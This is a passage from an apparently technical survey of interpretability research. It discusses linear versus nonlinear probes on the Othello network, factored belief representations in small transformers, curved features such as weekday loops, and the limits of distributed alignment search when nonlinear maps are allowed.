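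Their editing method was also simpler than gradient descent. To change a disc's owner, they added a fixed vector for that square and owner to the activations at every layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

Their control is weaker. They report that a linear probe on an untrained network reached only 34% to 37% accuracy, less than the roughly 47% it would get by always answering "empty", so something probably went wrong with that baseline. The controls by Li and colleagues partly make up for this. Their nonlinear probe failed to recover the colours from the untrained network, but it could have done so by combining ownership with the player to move if ownership had been easy to read there.

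### Colour as a product of two signs

For one occupied square, let

- $c = +1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white,
- $p = +1$ if black is to move and $-1$ if white is,
- $o = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent.

Then $c = o\,p$. For example, a black disc with white to move has $o = -1$ and $p = -1$, so $c = +1$.

Suppose that a layer has one unit for ownership and one for the player to move, so $\alpha = (o, p)$, and that all four combinations are equally common:

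| $o$ | $p$ | $c = o\,p$ |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |

A linear probe predicts $c$ by $k + a\,o + b\,p$. Since $o^2 = p^2 = 1$, the averages that determine the best weights are

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,o] = \mathbb{E}[p] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[c\,p] = \mathbb{E}[o] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[c] = 0.$$

All three weights are therefore zero, and $R^2 = 0$. Multiplying the two units recovers the colour exactly. A probe with two hidden ReLUs can do this too, because

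$$c = |o + p| - 1 = \max(o + p,\, 0) + \max(-o - p,\, 0) - 1.$$

Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had learned a computation of this kind, which he describes as the exclusive or of "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour".

If separate colour probes are trained for the two players, each should work and the two should point in opposite directions, because $c = o$ with black to move and $c = -o$ with white to move. Nanda found that probes for odd and even moves were nearly perfect, and that each was almost the negative of the other. A single colour probe for all moves has to average the two directions, which cancel.

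If the players alternate evenly but ownership has mean $m$ and is independent of $p$, the best score is $R^2 = m^2$. For example, if 60% of the discs on a square belong to the player who has just moved, then $m = -0.2$ and $R^2 = 0.04$. The probe achieves this score using only the second unit, by predicting that each disc belongs to whoever moved last.

Real colour probes did better than this because they also had to recognize empty squares, which is easy. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when someone has played there, and a linear probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. On average, 30 of the 64 squares (47%) are empty. A probe that recognizes all of them and guesses the colour of every disc would be right about $47 + 53/2 \approx 73\%$ of the time. Nanda and colleagues' linear colour probe was right 75.0% of the time,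 and Li and colleagues' was right 79.6% of the time. So the linear probes got most of their accuracy from empty squares and learned little about colour.

### Two pairs of factors for the same position

Ownership is the product of colour and player to move, $o = c\,p$. The map between the pairs $(c, p)$ and $(o, p)$ is invertible, since multiplying the first entry by $p$ converts either pair into the other.

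The general definition of factorization accepts both ownership and player, and colour and player, as factors. A layer $(o, p)$ already separates ownership from player. A smooth map can separate colour from player if we add a spare unit $w$ that always outputs 0. The map rotates the plane of $o$ and $w$ by the angle $90° \times (1 - p)$. If black is to move, the angle is 0° and $o$ is unchanged. If white is to move, the angle is 180° and $o$ becomes $-o$. The first coordinate is now the colour. Rotating back by the same angle undoes the map, so it is a diffeomorphism.

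The linear block test accepts only $(o, p)$ for this layer. Any combination $a\,o + b\,p$ equals $(a\,c + b)\,p$, which changes with the player unless $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so no coordinate can depend on colour alone. For a layer $(c, p)$, the test would accept only $(c, p)$. The linear test can therefore give evidence about which pair a layer represents, which the general definition cannot.

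This evidence comes from the contrast between the two probes. In the trained network, the linear probe for ownership succeeds, while the probe for colour on the same activations does little better than guessing. The ownership probe's success would not by itself be a reason to prefer ownership to colour, because a layer with three units $(o, p, c)$ would have perfect linear probes for both.

(On a real board, the squares are not factors in the strict sense, because the rules prevent them from varying freely. The algebra holds for each square separately, whatever the other squares contain.)

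### Poor factors or missed information

The linear test may have failed because black and white were the wrong factors. The network has to predict legal moves, which depend only on which discs belong to the player to move, so swapping all the colours along with the player leaves the legal moves unchanged. A later layer can therefore compute them from ownership without using $p$, but it would have to combine colours with $p$. People find it natural to describe a board by colours, which stay fixed until a disc is flipped, whereas the ownership of every unflipped disc changes with each move.

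The neuron for C0 fits this reading, and so do some of the attention heads that Nanda and colleagues examined. Each of these heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's.

The other reading, that the linear test missed information that was present, is also true. The layer determined nearly every colour, the nonlinear probe could recover these colours, and edits based on that probe changed the predictions as expected. Anyone who had relied on the linear colour probe would have concluded that the network hardly tracks the board. Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to those of Li and colleagues without contradicting them. The relabelling does undermine the conclusion that the representation is essentially nonlinear.

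The editing experiments give limited help in choosing between the readings. Flipping one disc while the same player is to move changes both its colour and its ownership, so the target board is the same under either description. A successful edit shows that the network uses information about that square, but not which description it uses. The vector edits add some evidence, because the same vector makes a disc "mine" whoever is to move, whereas a vector that makes a disc black would have to reverse direction when the player changes.

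A more direct test would be to edit the player to move after the network has computed the board. A black disc with black to move has $(o, p) = (1, 1)$. Changing $p$ to $-1$ with ownership fixed gives $(1, -1)$, a white disc with white to move, and doing this for every disc leaves the legal moves unchanged. Changing $p$ with colour fixed gives $(-1, -1)$, a black disc with white to move, and the legal moves generally change. If the later layers use ownership alone, pushing the activations along the direction for $p$ should hardly affect the predictions. Nanda suggests finding this direction from the vectors that encode each move's place in the list, by subtracting the average for odd places from the average for even ones.

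Nanda and colleagues warn that which factors seem natural can depend on the observer. They imagine a neuron in a model of gravity whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. One reason to prefer the second description is that gravitational force is inversely proportional to squared distance.

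The choice of factors needs limits, though. If any function of the input can be a factor, every layer passes a linear test, because its own units can serve as the factors. Trying relabellings until one works would be much like fitting a flexible map to the activations. The Othello relabelling is convincing because it applies one rule, with no fitted parameters, to every square, and because the task itself motivates that rule.

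Nanda learned afterwards that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted in advance that the probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello studies, had expected a truly nonlinear one. Olah was right about this network, but a simple relabelling may not exist for others, such as the small GRUs that store a sequence by magnitude.

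### Later work on the network

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the probes with a predictor that has no access to the network. The predictor receives only simple facts about the moves, such as who placed each disc and how long ago, and does not compute the flips. It predicts the colour labels with 80% accuracy and the ownership labels with 81%. On the same network, Garg's linear colour probe reached only 74%, while the linear ownership probe reached 99%, achieving 92% of the possible improvement over the predictor. This strengthens the case for ownership, because knowing where the discs were placed can't explain such a high score.

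Garg's nonlinear colour probe reached only 89%, or 45% of the possible improvement, probably because the training set was small, with about 4,700 positions per square. Earlier nonlinear probes reached 98% on the same network. The same examples were still enough for a linear probe to learn ownership almost perfectly, but not for the more flexible probe to learn to recover colour.

Other studies looked at how general the board representation is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear edits at certain layers changed the model's predictions, and that in deeper models the linear representation generally grew stronger with depth. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their features to the board without supervision. This result supports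 the claim that such models learn the board, but doesn't by itself favour ownership over colour.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the linear directions for the 64 squares have a common structure. Their probe has a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_k$ for each state (mine, yours or empty). A trained linear map turns the activations into a matrix $B$, and the probe scores state $k$ on square $s$ by

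$$r_s^\top B\, f_k.$$

The probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers per square vector and two per state vector. One main axis of the state vectors separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates occupied squares by owner. Edits based on this probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

The probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. Most of this reduction comes from removing a redundancy in the separate probes. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square are enough, which lowers the count to 65,536. Only the further reduction, from 64 to 52 numbers per square vector, is evidence of shared structure, and it is fairly modest. Since $B$ is a linear function of the activations, the result also gives no reason to return to a nonlinear account of the board.

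*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account of this network, in which it first updates its linear representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the complete board right. Few squares are empty by then, so simpler rules may be enough to predict the moves. Editing the board representation after move 30 still reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network continues to use the board late in the game, probably alongside simpler rules.

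## Transformers whose factors lie in separate linear subspaces

Two directions per square were enough to represent the board in the Othello network once the squares were labeled the right way. Language models often use more directions for a single factor because its values lie on a curve. A matrix can still separate that factor from the others if the curve lies in its own subspace. It is harder to tell whether a layer only stores two factors in separate subspaces or also stores products of them.

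### Loops for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied these loops in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They then averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The output probabilities also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and most of the rest on its neighbours.

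They compared distances between answers in the activations with distances along the curve of outputs. Letters and ages, which they also tested, lie on open curves:

| Answers | Correlation, measured along the activation curve | Correlation, measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The loops are probably not flat circles. For evenly spaced points on a perfect circle, the straight-line distance between two points correlates with the number of steps between them at 0.99 for seven points and 0.97 for twelve. The lower values in the table suggest that the loops bend through more than two dimensions. The linear block test allows for this, since a block can have any number of coordinates. A linear classifier can also pick out a single weekday, which, as *High-probability guarantees for linear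 accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes, is one point on the loop.

Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the activations with points on a path from one day to another. Along the curve, probability shifted through the days in order. Along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. The choice of path therefore affects the result of an edit, but only one factor, the answer, varies along the curve.

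### Adding months in base ten

A question about months has two factors, the starting month and the number of months to add. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for both in the same model using distributed alignment search, the linear-block search that had failed on the smallest GRUs. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches that of a hypothesized algorithm. For example, moving the representation of the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December.

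For months and weekdays, eight-dimensional subspaces worked best. At the last token of the question, swaps of either factor reached an IIA above 95% just before the MLP of layer 18, the part of the layer that applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swaps of the answer succeeded nearly every time. The MLP apparently takes two factors that a linear map can swap separately and combines them into a third, the answer.

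Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months in every layer at the position of the month's own name. At the last position, where the model computes the answer, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. This suggests that the model may not compute the answer by rotating along the circle.

The model seems to answer questions about months by adding ordinary numbers. August is month 8, so six months later is 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers copied the answer's subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model gave the matching month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Copying the subspace from the month question into an addition problem made the model answer 14. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of interventions, copying activations from such questions into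 an addition problem made it give the correct sum, which is 30 in this example.

Kantamneni and Tegmark had described the number code in 2025 as a helix, a curve that goes round a circle while it also advances along a line. In fact several circles are involved. Feucht and colleagues fitted linear probes for

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T},$$

where $n$ is the sum, and recovered them reliably for $T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50$ and $100$. The sum 22 sits at 72° on the circle for $T = 10$ and at 144° on the circle for $T = 5$.

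All these circles encode one factor, the sum, so this too is a curved factor and not a mixture. The verdict depends on how finely one divides the factors, though. The last digit of $n$ consists of two pieces of information that can vary separately, whether $n$ is even and what remains after division by 5. The circle for $T = 10$ multiplies them:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10} = (-1)^n \cos\frac{4\pi n}{5}.$$

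This is the same kind of product as disc colour in Othello. The code fails the linear block test if parity and remainder are treated as separate factors, but not if the whole number is treated as one factor.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model uses the circles by taking the probes they had trained on addition and using them to set a new sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted towards the new sum. But they had to make the edited features ten times their natural size, and they acknowledge that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. They also traced most of the computation in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its MLP. Switching these off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the MLP's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

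The neurons and the transfer between tasks matter because a linear swap can give a high IIA even when the model does not use the factor. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from grammar. Suppose one direction records the gender of a sentence's subject but affects nothing, and another determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that combines the two into one coordinate makes gender appear to control the verb, because replacing that coordinate moves the activations along both directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

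### Sums of curves

The number of characters in a text is another curved factor. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) finds it on a curve in a six-dimensional subspace of a language model's activations. Ten learned features reconstruct 150 points on the curve well, with only two or three neighbouring features active at a time. Only the count varies along this curve, so the curve isn't evidence of a mixture of factors either.

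Several such factors can share a layer if their contributions add up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the activations as

$$\alpha = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_N(x_N),$$

where each $f_j$ traces a curve or surface inside a subspace of its own, and only a few terms are present for any one input. They use this as a working model and don't claim that networks satisfy it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) puts forward a similar hypothesis for two parameters, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, that language models infer. If it holds, changing $\mu$ shifts the activations by the same vector at every $\sigma$.

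A sum does not guarantee separate blocks. The magnitude code, for example, is a sum whose terms all use the same directions. A matrix can separate the terms if their subspaces are linearly independent, meaning that no direction in one is a combination of directions in the others. The subspaces' dimensions must then add up to no more than the number of units. If the total is larger, the subspaces cannot all be independent, and separating the terms depends on most of them being absent at any given time.

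Even when a factor has its own linear subspace, a sparse autoencoder can make it look like a collection of unrelated features. Bhalla and colleagues show that the autoencoder can describe a curve with a small fixed group of features that spans the curve's subspace, or with features that each cover a short stretch of the curve, as with the character count. In practice they often found something in between, with many redundant features.

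Their pictures also include a likely mixture of factors. In Llama 3.1 8B, colours form a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface with hue running round it and lightness as the other dimension. In an idealized version, with hue $\theta$, lightness $\ell$ and a radius $\rho(\ell)$, the activations are

$$\big(\rho(\ell)\cos\theta,\; \rho(\ell)\sin\theta,\; \ell\big).$$

No matrix separates hue from lightness here, because every linear combination of the coordinates that depends on hue also depends on lightness. Dividing the first two coordinates by $\rho(\ell)$ separates the two factors, except at the tip of the bowl, where $\rho = 0$ and the surface narrows to a point. This exception is at least partly due to the choice of factors. Black has no hue, so a layer cannot give different activations to "black with a red hue" and "black with a blue hue". The picture shows only the directions of greatest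 variance, so hue might still have its own subspace in the directions left out.

### Two beliefs in one vector

A network that predicts a random sequence has to estimate the hidden state of the process behind it. Suppose that two processes run side by side, each with two hidden states. Let $p$ be the network's probability that the first process is in state 1, and $q$ the same for the second. If the beliefs are independent, the probabilities of the four joint states are

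$$\alpha = \big(pq,\;\; p(1-q),\;\; (1-p)q,\;\; (1-p)(1-q)\big).$$

For $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$ this is $(0.24, 0.56, 0.06, 0.14)$. The first two entries add up to $p$, the first and third add up to $q$, and all four add up to 1. An invertible matrix therefore turns $\alpha$ into

$$(p,\; q,\; pq,\; 1).$$

This is the earlier layer $(x, y, xy)$ with a constant added, and it fails the linear block test for the same reason.

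One coupling step removes the product:

$$(p,\; q,\; r,\; 1) \;\mapsto\; (p,\; q,\; r - pq,\; 1).$$

In the example, $r - pq = 0.24 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0$, so the joint code satisfies the general definition. A layer that computes only $(p, q)$ also satisfies it, so the definition can't distinguish a network that represents all joint states from one that keeps two separate beliefs.

Linear probes can't distinguish the two codes either, since they recover $p$ and $q$ perfectly from both. The codes differ in how much the activations vary in the direction of the product. If $p$ and $q$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, that direction accounts for one seventh of the joint code's variance, and $p$ and $q$ account for three sevenths each. Reducing the joint code to two dimensions by PCA would then remove exactly the product direction, and the code would pass the linear test, so one has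 to count dimensions before any such projection. If both states are always certain, so that $p$ and $q$ are each 0 or 1, all three directions have equal variance, and the joint code becomes the one-hot code for pairs.

### Five processes in one token

To test which of the two codes transformers learn, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences that came from five random processes running in parallel (*Transformers learn factored representations*).

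Three of the processes have three hidden states and three output symbols. At each step the state stays the same with probability 70% and changes to each of the other two with probability 15%. The symbol then matches the new state 60% of the time. The other two processes have four symbols and no finite set of hidden states, but three numbers can summarize everything in their past that helps predict their future. The five symbols, one from each process, combine into one token, so there are $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ different tokens, plus a marker for the start of the sequence. The transformer receives only the token's number, which doesn't indicate that the token has parts.

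The joint code has far more dimensions than the code for separate beliefs. A belief about one three-state process consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves two free numbers. Five separate beliefs therefore take $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. Five such processes have $3^5 = 243$ joint states, so a joint belief takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. The 232 extra dimensions hold products of two or more beliefs. The counts are the same for the processes used here, since each has a three-dimensional description with one constraint.

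Separate beliefs are sufficient for prediction because of the way a transformer produces its output. It computes a score for each token and exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products. If the processes are independent, the probability of a token is a product with one factor per process, so its logarithm is

$$\log P(z_1, \dots, z_5) = \log P_1(z_1) + \dots + \log P_5(z_5),$$

where $z_n$ is the symbol from process $n$. Each term depends on one belief only, so the scores don't need any products of beliefs.

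Shai and colleagues predicted that the activations would concentrate in 10 dimensions and that each process would have its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. They stress that a nonlinear map able to recover the factors wouldn't satisfy their hypothesis, which concerns the code that the network itself uses. They examined the activations after the last of four layers and counted how many principal components it took to reach 95% of the variance:

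| Network or code | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Joint code, predicted | 135 |
| Separate code, predicted | 10 |
| Transformer before training | about 100 |
| Transformer after training | 11 |

The transformers in the main experiments had only 120 units, too few for the full joint code. The important control is a set of larger models, with up to 480 units, that had plenty of room for the joint code but still used the separate one.

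To find each process's subspace, the researchers varied that process's symbols, kept the others fixed, and applied PCA to the resulting activations. Capturing 95% of the variance took a total of 14 dimensions across the five subspaces, compared with 12 for all these activations pooled. The researchers interpret the similar numbers as evidence that the subspaces are approximately orthogonal, but they show only that the subspaces share few directions. For example, the lines from the origin through $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ share no direction but meet at 45°.

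The second measure does test whether the subspaces are perpendicular, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 when one contains the other. Training reduced it sharply for all ten pairs of processes, though only for the first two principal components of each. The linear block test doesn't require perpendicular subspaces, so these transformers come close to passing it on either measure.

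The separation begins before the first layer, in the table that assigns a vector to each token. After training, this table had about 12 non-negligible dimensions, as expected if each factor's symbols occupy a separate subspace. Three symbols form a triangle, which spans two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron, which spans three. Three factors with three symbols each and two with four therefore span $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$ dimensions.

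The processes don't have to be fully independent. In another experiment, they formed a chain in which the symbols of earlier processes influenced later ones. Anyone who sees the tokens knows those symbols and can still update the belief about each process separately, and the activations again settled at about 10 dimensions. Recurrent networks showed a weaker preference for the factored representation. A plain recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 units needed about 16, still far below the number predicted for a joint representation.

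### When separate beliefs lose information

Shai and colleagues then made the separate code inadequate by replacing some tokens at random. A small example shows why this creates a problem. Suppose that two binary states are equally likely to take any of their four combinations. A token names both states correctly with probability 80%, and otherwise names one of the four combinations at random. After a token that names state 1 for both, the beliefs are:

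| Combination | Joint belief | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each state has probability 0.9 of being 1, but the two beliefs are correlated because the token was either informative about both states or possibly wrong about both. Two separate beliefs are not enough to represent this correlation. The earlier coupling step doesn't remove the third coordinate either, since $r - pq$ is now $0.85 - 0.81 = 0.04$.

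The researchers trained transformers with up to half of the tokens replaced. At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although this smaller code loses information that would improve the predictions. With little noise, the activations stayed at about 10 dimensions. At higher noise levels, they slowly spread into more dimensions as the loss continued to fall. With 20% of the tokens replaced, they still ended up close to the code that keeps the factors in separate subspaces.

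Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separate factors and expect it to extend to larger models. The experiments support such a bias in small transformers on artificial data. For the noisy runs, however, the main evidence is a count of dimensions, which does not by itself show that the ten dimensions consist of one pair per process. The early collapse may also have a simpler cause, since networks tend to learn products more slowly than the factors themselves.

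### How quickly networks learn products

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how this happens in a simple case. They consider two binary factors, $s$ for shape and $c$ for colour, each $+1$ or $-1$. The average activations for the four combinations always have the form

$$\alpha(s, c) = g_0 + s\,g_S + c\,g_C + s\,c\,g_{SC}$$

for some vectors $g$. If $g_{SC}$ is zero, changing the shape shifts the activations by $2g_S$ whatever the colour. Otherwise the shift is $2(g_S + g_{SC})$ for one colour and $2(g_S - g_{SC})$ for the other.

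Yang and colleagues measure the cosine of the angle between these two shifts and call it abstraction. They assume that the vectors $g$ are perpendicular to each other, in which case

$$\text{abstraction} = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{|g_{SC}|^2}{|g_S|^2}.$$

This measure does distinguish the joint code from the separate one. The separate code, $(p, q)$, scores 1. The joint code scores 0.72 if each belief is either 0.3 or 0.7, and 0 if both beliefs are always certain.

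The theory describes a linear network with one hidden layer, trained with a squared-error loss, whose output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. Let $\lambda_m$ be the strength of one term $m$ (shape, colour or their product) in the hidden layer, and $\lambda_m^x$ and $\lambda_m^y$ its strength in the inputs and in the targets. Then

$$\frac{d\lambda_m}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda_m\,\lambda_m^x\,\lambda_m^y}{(1 + \gamma\lambda_m)^2},$$

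where a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty on large output weights. While $\lambda_m$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda_m^x \lambda_m^y$.

Suppose the product is as strong as shape in the inputs but has only 4% of its strength in the targets. Its growth rate is then 4% of the rate for shape. If both start at the same small strength, the product has grown by a factor of only 1.2 when shape has grown a hundredfold. Abstraction is then about 0.98. The growth of shape later slows down and the product partly catches up, and abstraction falls towards its final value. With $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ for the ratio $\nu$ in the inputs and targets, that value is

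$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{0.04}}{1 + \sqrt{0.04}} \approx 0.67.$$

Smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. The noisy transformers behaved similarly, first using separate beliefs and only later adding dimensions. The theory would explain that first stage without a special preference for factors, because the products contribute less to the targets. The resemblance is only qualitative, since the transformers are nonlinear and have five processes and a different loss. The theory also assumes that shape and colour have perpendicular directions, so it can't explain why training makes the subspaces of different factors perpendicular.

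Deeper networks reach higher abstraction when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. When the inputs score 0 and the targets 0.9, the last hidden layer ends with a score of 0.63 in a network with one hidden layer and 0.85 in a network with six. Small convolutional networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes also reached higher abstraction when they were deeper or had smaller initial weights.

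Nonlinearities such as ReLU tend to have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues prove that, for very wide layers under the same symmetry assumptions, applying a ReLU never increases the size of the abstraction score and generally reduces it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, using 18 concepts such as the difference between English and Spanish words. Removing the nonlinearity from the MLP just before the measured activations raised abstraction for all 18 concepts. Linear probes also transferred to new words at least as well for 17 of them, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

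## Nonlinear maps that also fit untrained networks

In two studies, researchers ran distributed alignment search with only linear changes of coordinates. They found separate subspaces for the starting month and the number of months to add in Llama 3.1 8B, but none for the tokens in the smallest GRUs. Researchers could allow any invertible map instead, since a network may store its variables in a nonlinear code, but the search then becomes so flexible that it succeeds even on networks with random weights.

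### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. It is an abstraction of the network if changing one of its intermediate variables affects the answer in the same way as changing the matching part of the network's activations.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20°,

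$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20° - x_2\sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20° + x_2\cos 20°,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The obvious algorithm stores the two inputs as separate variables and then combines them.

To test the match, we take $(0, 1)$ as the base input and $(1, 1)$ as the source, and copy the first variable from the source. In the algorithm both variables are now 1, so the output should be "true". If we copy the unit $h_1$, the activations become $(0.60, 0.94)$. Their sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false". But if we rotate the activations back by 20°, copy the first coordinate and rotate them forward again, we get $(0.60, 1.28)$. The sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm therefore matches the network in the rotated coordinates, though not unit by unit.

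Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training:

1. Pick a base and a source input, run the algorithm on the base with one variable copied from the source, and note its answer.
2. Apply the map $T$ to the network's activations for both inputs, copy the variable's block, undo $T$, and run the rest of the network.
3. Adjust $T$ by gradient descent so that the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

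With $D$ for the diagonal matrix that has ones for the copied coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the second step replaces the base activations by

$$\alpha' = T^{-1}\big((I - D)\,T(\alpha_{\text{base}}) + D\,T(\alpha_{\text{source}})\big).$$

Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new swaps. $T$ is trained only on the network's final answers, and the training objective doesn't require each block to depend only on its own variable.

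### Hierarchical equality

The standard test problem has four inputs $x_1, \dots, x_4$, and the network has to classify whether $(x_1 = x_2)$ and $(x_3 = x_4)$ have the same truth value. The answer is "yes" for A, A, B, B because both pairs match, and "yes" for A, B, C, D because neither does. It is "no" for A, A, B, C because only the first pair matches.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network on this problem and reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that first computes the two equalities and then compares them. They also report that the network's blocks for the equalities don't break down into separate representations of the inputs.

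That extra check matters because a second experiment failed it despite also reaching an IIA of 100%. The experiment used a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. A block that seemed to encode the relation between the differing words (for example, that a dog is a mammal) turned out to consist of representations of the two words. IIA can therefore be perfect even when a network has only stored what it needs to compute a relation, and hasn't computed it.

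### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, dropped the restriction to linear maps. Their Theorem 1 states that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

1. One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts and digital images.
2. Every layer is injective.
3. For every layer and every answer, some vector of activations makes the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
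4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The second provably holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, provided the network computes with unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models because their last layer has fewer units than the vocabulary has tokens, so some tokens might never be the model's top prediction. This seems to be rare in practice.

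The proof constructs $T$ as a kind of look-up table, which a small example can show. Take two factors $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and a network that has to say whether they are equal. One of its layers has two units and puts the four inputs in a row:

| Input | $(x, y)$ | Activations | Coordinates under $T$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | equal |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | different |
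| 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | different |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 4) | equal |

The rest of the network outputs "different" if the first unit is between 1.5 and 3.5, and "equal" otherwise. Suppose the algorithm stores $x$ as a variable and later compares it with $y$. We use the first coordinate under $T$ as the block for $x$ and keep the second as the spare.

Copying the first coordinate from input 3 into input 1 gives $(3, 1)$. We can tell from these two numbers that $x$ came from input 3 and $y$ from input 1, so $x = 1$, $y = 0$, and the algorithm's answer is "different". No input has the coordinates $(3, 1)$, so we can choose where $T^{-1}$ sends them. We choose unused activations for which the network answers "different", such as $(2, 5)$. The pair $(2, 1)$ combines $x = 0$ with $y = 0$, so we send it to $(1, 5)$, where the network answers "equal". Doing this for all twelve mixed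 pairs gives an IIA of 100%. The network has not compared anything after the swap, because we wrote the answers into $T^{-1}$.

The general proof follows the same plan. The inputs are countable, so each can have its own value in every coordinate. Networks are continuous, so the third assumption provides a whole neighbourhood of activations for each answer, which is enough for all the mixed combinations. The proof then extends $T$ to an invertible map of the whole space, which need not be continuous. For finitely many inputs, $T$ can be a diffeomorphism, because in two or more dimensions a diffeomorphism can move any finite set of points to any distinct targets.

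The map in the example is not a separating map, because every coordinate encodes the whole input, and the general definition of factorization does not allow a coordinate for $x$ to depend on $y$. With a separating map and factors that vary freely, a swap produces the activations that the network has for the new combination, whereas the look-up table sends swaps to activations that no input produces. An IIA of 100% is therefore no evidence that $T$ has separated anything, unless one also checks the blocks or the patched activations.

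The proof needs the fifth assumption only for swaps that leave the activations unchanged, for instance when base and source are the same input. In every other case, $T^{-1}$ determines the answer. This suggests that a flexible map could also score well on a network that cannot do the task, although the theorem doesn't cover such networks.

### Matrices and reversible networks on the same perceptron

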